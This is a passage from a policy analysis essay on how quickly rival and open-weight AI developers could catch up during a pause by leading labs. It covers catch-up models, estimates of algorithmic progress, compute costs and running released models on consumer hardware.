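Just over 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. At this speed it would close the gap in less than eight months. But if the leader has stopped, every step forward leaves less to learn, and the larger part of the follower's progress shrinks. Its own research speeds up meanwhile, because its computing capacity and its models improve, though it starts from a low level. Solving the equation with these parameters gives the following path:

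| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Own research per month | From the leader per month | Share from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.0385 | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.0229 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0105 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0% |

The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its six-month lag would suggest. Nearly 40 percent of the gap remains after six months.

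Both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan chose the follower's research speed and δ to reproduce them. In the model, a six-month lag becomes a 12-month catch-up time only if about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader, though nobody has measured the true share. In a simpler version in which the follower's research speed stays constant, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would require 94 percent, and an eight-month lag 58 percent.

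The follower catches up much sooner if it does more of its own research. Gan keeps the lag at six months and the follower's initial speed the same, but lowers the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader. At 61 percent, the catch-up time falls to 9.1 months, and at 41 percent, to 7.6. A follower that learns nothing from the leader and keeps pace through its own research catches up in six months, the same as its lag. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. This is shorter than the lag because the follower makes the same progress later than the leader did, when both countries have more compute.

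These variants can be compared with Epoch AI's tenfold compute gap. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the main example's follower, whose own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, has the equivalent of only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at about 32 percent of the leader's speed (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). That puts it between the 61 and 41 percent variants, with a catch-up time of roughly eight to nine months. A developer with a twentieth of the compute would take between nine and twelve months. The tenfold gap therefore suggests that 12 months is on the long side for a well-funded open developer six months behind.

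Measures against distillation would lengthen the catch-up time. Halving δ raises it from 12 months to 14.9 in the main example, while a 25 percent cut in the follower's own research speed raises it to 13.5. If the follower could learn nothing from the leader after the halt, catching up would take about 20 months under the same equations. No safeguard on a company's service could achieve that, because knowledge would still spread through published papers and former employees.

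The equation also leaves out that a follower with access to a paused company's model could use it to speed up its own research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build software for training its own models and to work on new model designs. A paused company's model would be just as useful for such work at the end of the pause as at the start, so this benefit would not fade.

A leader could also slow down without stopping, as Amodei proposes. In Gan's model, the follower can overtake only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower could through its own research alone. The leader can prevent this by devoting just under 0.9 percent of its compute to developing more capable models, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it devotes only 0.5 percent to them and a quarter to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. So in this model a leader could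 slow down greatly and stay ahead, but its lead would shrink, leaving less time to react if it later had to stop.

### The shrinking response window

The paper's title refers to a problem that arises when both countries agree to pause. Neither trains stronger models, so the capability gap stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. The later the follower secretly breaks the agreement, the faster it advances. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at once, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. This catch-up time is the response window, in which the leader must discover the breach and restart its own programme to avoid falling behind.

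A shorter window makes the agreement more expensive to police. Gan gives each outcome a value, in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and if inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and the result is the race. Cheating stops being attractive when the probability p of being caught is high enough:

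p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5, so p ≈ 0.32

A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a government that weighs the values in this way, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to uncover a breach at an average rate of 0.032 per month. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate, or 0.86 units, well below the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. The highest rate either would pay for is 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 per month, at which the chance of being caught takes 6.9 months to reach 32 percent. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. Until then, in Gan's terms, cooperation is supportable, meaning that both countries can be willing to pay for monitoring and to comply. After that, the monitoring needed would cost each country more than it gains by avoiding the race.

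| Assumption | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.8 | never |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 | never |

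Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In the example, it lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring. When monitoring costs half as much, the length of the agreement sets the limit of 31.8 months, because the example pause lasts 36 months and after month 31.8 a cheating country could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

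The dates depend heavily on the chosen values. If computing capacity doubles every three months, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Gan also replaced the mild risks in the game with those of the underlying scenario, in which an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would then rather let the follower overtake it than restart the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust than any date, because it holds whenever computing capacity for research keeps growing while the frontier stands still. It would also apply to open-weight developers.

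### From a rival country to open-weight developers

The inputs to Gan's paper are judgments about a scenario, which Gan does not present as estimates. The follower in that scenario is a rival country with one national programme, so applying the results to open-weight developers is an inference. The basic mechanism should still apply, since open developers also learn from closed models and would also find less to learn as the gap narrowed. But open developers differ from a country in several ways, some of which would help them catch up faster and others of which would slow them down.

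There are many open developers, and the catch-up time depends on the fastest. They can also learn from one another, whereas the follower in Gan's equation learns only from the leader. An open developer that publishes a better method helps all the others. According to Tom's Hardware, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If different developers make different discoveries, this exchange could continue after the closed leader stopped, and the group would slow down less than Gan's follower does.

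On the other hand, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have no shared budget. A government could concentrate its country's chips on one training run, but these companies each have to pay for their own experiments, and they repeat much of one another's work, so each can train less than their combined compute suggests. It is also unclear whether their capacity would keep doubling every six months during a pause. Investors might lose interest in a field whose leaders had stopped, or they might pay for more chips because they see a rare chance to overtake those leaders. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and acknowledges that a pause could change it.

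Every developer also decides whether to publish each model's weights. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed, according to Epoch AI. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay in 2024 calling open models the way forward, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu became more open after DeepSeek-R1, releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly. If the leaders stopped, a developer that caught up with them would own one of the best models in the world and have a stronger commercial reason to charge for access than it had as a follower. A follower could therefore catch up without any open-weight model reaching that level.

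Open models would catch up if even one developer at the frontier published its weights. If five developers reached the frontier and each had an independent 30 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one did would be 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice the decisions are connected, which makes it more likely that all of them publish or none do. Several Chinese laboratories opened their models after R1, and a government could tell all the companies in its country to stop publishing.

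The paper's deterrence argument applies less well to open developers. It relies on a follower that wants the agreement to survive and fears that cheating will restart the race. An open developer that never joined has no such benefit to lose. A restart would also repair less of the damage, because the leader could regain first place but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

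Even if the catch-up time is right, the benefit of a pause depends on how long the follower's systems stay dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. That result assumes that all danger ends when the first country completes its development, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it has completed its own development, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99 percent to 94 percent. Open-weight models fit the second assumption better, because people could go on modifying them whatever the leader did. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance falls from 94 percent to 47 percent, so a company that paused alone would have good reason to publish its safety research so that others,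 including the developers trying to catch up, could use it.

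## How quickly the computing needed for a given capability falls

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, with estimates ranging from about threefold to about sixtyfold. If only the largest companies can afford a training run today, a small company could afford to reach the same capability in nearly six years at the slowest of these rates, or in about a year and a half at the fastest.

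### Three trends behind one premise

Three trends bear on the third premise, that the computing open developers need will become widely available. The first is algorithmic progress. If it divides the FLOP needed for a fixed capability by r every year, then:

compute needed after t years = today's compute / rᵗ

Better chips reduce the price of each FLOP. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOPs each year, in line with past trends in chip prices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the gain at about 1.5 times.

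Finally, the world's computing capacity grows as people buy more chips. The installed capacity of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months (2.3x a year), according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Gan's model of a rival country assumed a doubling every six months. The response window in that model would shrink more slowly if capacity during a pause grew only as fast as Nvidia's installed base has.

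A pause could affect each trend separately. Limits on research would lower r, and limits on chip production would slow the growth of capacity. A cap on the size of training runs would do neither directly.

### Estimates of the rate

The most familiar figure, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of training data count for more every year, and estimated the rate of improvement by fitting the equation to models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months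 across 231 models (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a reduction of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

Anson Ho, who led the study, has since become more doubtful about it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data. He also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's objection that the study assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If better methods and more compute tend to go together, the study's equation may not separate their effects correctly. The study also covered only pre-training, so its 3x excludes what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

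Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability, an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data behind it. To separate the two, the researchers needed models that differed in size but not in recipe. They found three such families, all from Meta, and got an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

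e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The rounded estimate is 6x, but the range across the three families is 1x to 50x. Llama 2 alone gives 4x, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The estimate depends largely on only twelve models, four from each family.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher set thresholds every five points on the Artificial Analysis index. For each threshold, he fitted a line over time to the training compute of the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. In the median trend, the compute needed fell by 16x a year. In an average that gave more weight to the thresholds with the most data, it fell by 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

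The individual lines fell at rates from 2x to almost 30,000x a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about as capable and took far less, and nobody thinks methods improved that much in a week. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which made up for inefficient training by using more compute, accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the weighted average, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Their forecasts for the following year were similar. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall twentyfold, and the commenter expected about thirteenfold. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval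 from 2x to 200x.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) help explain why the estimates are so far apart. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. After allowing for differences between developers, they found that models from the end of the period needed 7.5 times less compute than models from the beginning to reach the same score, or about 3.5x less a year. They also tracked the smallest model that could reach a fixed low score. The compute needed to train that model fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, those declines average about 6x and 60x a year.

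The same models therefore give roughly 3.5x, 6x or 60x, depending on whether one measures the typical developer or the most efficient one. The argument from open models requires only that one developer succeed, which favours the higher figures. But the most efficient model on record is also the most likely to rank first because its compute was estimated wrongly or because it was trained heavily for the test. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single company, some models turned compute into performance about 40 times as efficiently as others.

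Other recent figures are mostly at the lower end. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x. Amodei guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. An estimate based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, is 3.2x, although the cost of running a model can fall without the cost of training one changing.

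The rate also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates fitted to older models still described newer ones well, which suggests little progress at a fixed compute budget. In mathematical reasoning, the best expected score kept rising. A single value of r therefore hides large differences between tasks, and the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall faster or slower than the average.

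After reviewing the literature up to early 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. For catching up, 10x seems a reasonable central figure if research continues freely.

### Catching up with a known result

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. The first developer to reach a new level may use far more compute than necessary to be sure of success. Followers already know the level can be reached and can work for months on reducing the compute required. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 was the best open pre-trained model of its time and took a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. DeepSeek achieved this mostly through its own improvements to the model's design.

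Efficiency contributes much less to performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold for those models during the period they studied. Scher's figure of 16x to 60x is therefore a poor guide to how fast open developers could move past the level at which the leaders stopped. To do so, they would need much more compute or real advances of their own.

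Distillation accounts for some of the difference. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student model, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Counted this way, that is a thirtyfold improvement, even though the teacher had to be trained first.

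Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 6x estimate for this reason, but some probably remained because developers often don't disclose distillation. Scher included them, arguing that followers will have existing models to learn from and so really will need less computing. He is mostly right about catching up during a pause, but distillation can shrink a model only so far, and further reductions would have to come from better methods and data.

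Other savings may also happen only once. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That switch took place during the two and a half years covered by Scher's data. Suppose that a rate of 16x a year over that whole period included one such tenfold gain:

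16^2.5 ≈ 1,000
1,000 / 10 = 100
100^(1/2.5) ≈ 6.3

Without that gain, the rate would have been about 6x a year. This figure is only an illustration, because many of his lines cover less than a year and not every model on them is a reasoning model. But a single large improvement in a short period can make the long-run rate look much faster than it is. Reasoning models also use more compute when they run, which offsets part of the compute they save in training.

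### What the rates imply

Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirteen times the size of Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, it would occupy about 145,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 290. Getting from one to the other requires a 500-fold reduction, which takes:

t = ln(500) / ln(r)

The dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the computing needed, because chips also improve. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 × r each year.

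| r, per year | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until the cost is 500 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Assumption, with research restricted | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| 3x | History, 2012–2023 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Raising r from 3x to 6x brings the date forward by more than two years, while raising it from 16x to 60x brings the date forward by about eight months. For a pause meant to last five years or more, it matters little whether the true rate is 10x or 60x, because the computing requirement would fall more than 500-fold either way. It matters much more whether the rate could fall to 3x or below.

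Hardware matters most when research is slow. If research cuts the computing needed by a factor of 60 each year, cheaper chips save a follower about a month. If the factor is 1.5, they shorten the wait from fifteen years to a little over eight. A government that restricted research but let chips keep improving would therefore lose nearly half the delay, at least against followers limited only by money.

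The formula assumes that the compute needed keeps falling at the same rate. Some capabilities may need a minimum amount of compute whatever the method, and none of these studies shows what that minimum would be. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold reductions that Mertens and colleagues observed were for a score of just 15 percent.

### Whether the rate would hold in a pause

All the historical rates come from a period when the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold each year. If algorithmic progress depends on that growth, a pause on large runs would slow that progress too.

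In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10x. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100x. A 2024 study had implied 22,000x for the same period, 2012 to 2023.

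They attribute most of the difference to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The advantage of transformers grows with scale. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that this switch alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and amount of data contributes another factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements a factor of 2.6, which multiply to a total of roughly 3,400.

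If that is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries comes from a few old ones that help more as compute grows. If everyone had stopped increasing training compute in 2017, developers would still have had transformers but gained much less from them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that small developers benefit less from this progress than large ones. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, algorithms may have improved only about 20x in a decade, less than the 32x improvement from better chips.

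Ho thinks this evidence is important but far from conclusive. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs, and the result depends on extending the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which he suspects account for most recent progress. In the year before he wrote, capabilities kept rising although training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

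Progress might also depend on compute for experiments, because many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, and others work only at scale. For example, training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of effort. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, which it acknowledges is contestable. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

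AI systems themselves might, however, make up for missing compute. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without a new large training run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for current models to sustain an acceleration by themselves, with no growth in staff or computing, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reported gains among engineers suggest about 9 percent, though the figure has been rising. They describe the calculation as rough and list experimental compute among the things that could hold such a process back.

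The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on what it covers. A cap on the size of training runs would still let companies use their chips for experiments, including chips they would otherwise have needed for larger runs. It would prevent methods from becoming more effective through scale, but it wouldn't stop better data or new methods that work at smaller sizes. On the scale that Ho and colleagues constructed, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, and algorithmic progress at constant compute would account for about 0.3 units of that (range 0.1 to 0.5). With a cap alone, progress might therefore continue at more than half its present speed, or considerably slower if the argument about scale is correct.

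Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that governments would have to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs, and at some point dangerous models might need so little compute that developers could train them on unmonitored machines. How well anyone could enforce limits on research is a separate problem. The 1.5x in the table is an assumed figure for limits that mostly work. Nobody has yet observed algorithmic progress under such restrictions.

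### Meek models

If the leading developers pause, falling compute requirements let others reach the level at which the leaders stopped. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make the stronger claim that "meek" models, their term for those built on small budgets, would come close to the leaders' models even without a pause.

Their argument rests on diminishing returns. In the scaling law they use, a model trained with C FLOP has a loss of:

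1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

No model can get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is avoidable, but each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute. Imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, which in the paper buys 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends the same amount every year and benefits only from cheaper chips (1.4x) and better algorithms (2.8x), so its effective compute grows by 3.9x a year. The other also increases its spending by 3.57x a year, so its effective compute grows by 14x. The equations then give:

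| Years | Leader's spending as a multiple of the meek developer's | Avoidable loss, meek | Avoidable loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years. By year ten the leader's advantage has halved, even though it is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much. The authors conclude that regulators may have a limited "governance window" in which only a few large organisations have the most capable models, and that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop others from getting them later.

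The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older one, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the gap keeps widening for about ten years. The argument also holds only if small differences in loss mean small differences in ability, which may not be true for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without error in 37 percent of attempts, compared with 13 percent for a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time. In the paper's analysis of tasks with several steps, the leader keeps its advantage for longer as the number of steps grows. The paper adds that in competitive settings, such as games, a small advantage can decide who wins.

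They also assume that models learn from a fixed body of human text, in which there is less and less left to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data remove that limit, because a model can practise on new problems and develop skills that people don't have. The authors are uncertain whether their conclusion still holds when models are trained this way, and developers have shifted heavily toward these methods since 2025.

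The paper's own data are mixed. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models overall and the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. But those prices reflect the cost of running a model, and a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train. In a comparison by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing.

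Two later papers from the same group at MIT also count against the model. The model assumes that better algorithms help a $1,000 training run as much as a frontier one, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains come with scale. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 77 percent of the best model's performance at the beginning of the period they studied and 88 percent at the end. In their data, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50 percent to 69 percent. Returns of that size give the largest developers good reason to keep spending. While they do, small developers are unlikely to catch up, so a pause would help small developers mainly by stopping the frontier from advancing.

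## Running released models on consumer hardware

In 2025, a person with one top gaming graphics card could run open-weight models about as capable as the world's best models were six to twelve months earlier. The strongest open models of 2026 are far too large to run on such a card. A pause would leave both kinds in use, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Memory instead of computation

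Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without repeating the computation used to train it. They need enough memory to hold the weights and enough computing power to process their own prompts.

Training also requires more memory and communication between chips than running a finished model. The developer has to store a pending correction for every weight and a record of earlier corrections, which takes several times as much memory as the weights alone. A large run uses thousands of chips that must keep exchanging corrections, which is difficult over an ordinary internet connection. Copies of a finished model can run on different computers without exchanging anything.

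People can also shrink a finished model by rounding its weights, a step called quantisation. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to about a quarter and costs some accuracy. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model, plus memory for the text the model is working on and for the software. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory (29.8 GiB in the binary units that software uses), a model with 40 billion parameters just fits:

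weights: 40 × 10⁹ × 0.54 bytes ≈ 20.1 GiB
working memory for 8,000 tokens of text ≈ 6.6 GiB
software ≈ 2 GiB
total ≈ 28.7 GiB

Longer texts leave less room on the card for the model. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take 15 GiB of working memory. By the same arithmetic, the card could then hold only about 25 billion parameters.

### What fits on one gaming card

*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, August 2025) compared models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. Models could have up to 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch fitted one trend line to the best scores of the small models and another to those of the frontier models, then measured the average time between the two lines.

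| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Several benchmarks combined | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

For example, Alibaba released an updated Qwen3 model with 31 billion parameters in July 2025. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which had come out almost eight months earlier. It was still slightly behind o1 on each of the other three measures.

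Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In Epoch's data, for example, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 54 percent in June 2024. But Phi-4's LM Arena rating was 82 points lower, which means that users would prefer Claude's answer about 62 percent of the time. Phi-4 also rated below a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that had scored only 31 percent on GPQA Diamond. Tuning is one possible explanation, though users also reward tone and breadth of knowledge.

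Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of small models too. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison of 17 benchmarks described earlier, found that open models of all sizes trailed by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Adding the same difference to the single-card lag on GPQA Diamond would raise it from seven months to more than eleven.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives a partial update for a larger machine, Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 GB of memory throughout the period. In May 2024, the best open model that would run on it scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. In May 2026, the best was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural zero, so the ratio between two scores means little. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on the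 laptop only in a version that rounds many of its weights to about two bits. Epoch cautions that such extreme rounding tends to reduce quality considerably, so the laptop version may be weaker than the score suggests.

By November 2026, a laptop with 36 GB of memory could run three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, according to *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026). In tests, all three passed nearly every check on routine jobs, such as calling software tools or extracting data from sentences. The smallest, the only one to attempt every task, often failed at precise work, such as writing database queries and search patterns.

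### The size of the leading open models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's technical description, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot publishes in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes
1,400 GB / 32 GB ≈ 44 cards

At $2,500 each, 44 cards would cost $110,000, not counting the computers to hold them or any working memory. The description lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as compatible hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December 2026, is the same size.

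Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to 896 sub-networks called experts, and it selects 16 of them for each token. It therefore uses only 104 billion parameters per token, but the computer has to keep every expert available because the next token may use different ones. A dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, uses every parameter for every token.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Memory at 4 bits | 32 GB cards for the weights | Operations per token |
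|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 203 GB | 7 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 12 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 44 | 2 × 10¹¹ |

Kimi K3 needs about seven times as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B but only a quarter as much computation per token. This suits data centres, where many users share one set of weights, but not a single user with one graphics card.

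A model too large for a graphics card can still run on it if some of its experts are kept in the computer's ordinary memory. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a program that runs a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters on a 12 GB gaming card. The model has 24,576 small experts and uses ten per token. Strata keeps the most frequently used experts on the card, the full set in ordinary memory, and a 29 GB lookup table on disk. According to the project, it produces 50 to 90 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Epoch's study excluded arrangements like this one because it counted only models that fit entirely on the card. Epoch expected such arrangements to reduce the lag modestly but run more slowly.

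The same trick works poorly for Kimi K3. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which take up 52 GB. If a computer had to read all of them from a disk at 10 GB a second, each token would take about five seconds, and a thousand-token answer would take nearly an hour and a half.

Smaller models will probably reach Kimi K3's level eventually. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk by the founder of a company that sells software for local AI, predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. He relied partly on the "densing law", a trend that researchers found across 51 open models, in which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every three and a half months. To shrink to 40 billion parameters, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would need:

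GLM-5.2: 3.5 × log₂(744 / 40) ≈ 15 months
Kimi K3: 3.5 × log₂(2,800 / 40) ≈ 21 months

The researchers measured the trend on five standard benchmarks, using models that had only been pre-trained, so it may not hold for agents that work on long tasks. Osman also says that Qwen 3.6-27B beats a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from a few months earlier, although the larger model still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

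Osman calls his forecast conservative, but it implies a longer lag than Epoch's. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so under his forecast a single card would reach that level two years after the best closed models did. The lag may have grown since 2025 as the best models became much larger, or Osman may be too cautious. There is too little evidence from 2026 to tell which.

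### What a pause can do about published weights

Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence lets people modify and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A government could order Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, to delete them, which would make them harder for new users to find. Existing copies would still work, and anyone who has one could share it again.

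Authorities have more influence over companies that run models for customers than over people who run them at home. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI while it runs, such as monitoring use or restricting what a system may do, and found that large commercial providers already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. But these ratings assume that the provider cooperates. Someone who runs a model at home has no provider to monitor requests or close an account, and can fine-tune away restrictions built into the model. A pause that also covered the use of dangerous models could therefore limit commercial hosting of Kimi K3.1 Pro while barely affecting private use.

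### Improving a model after its release

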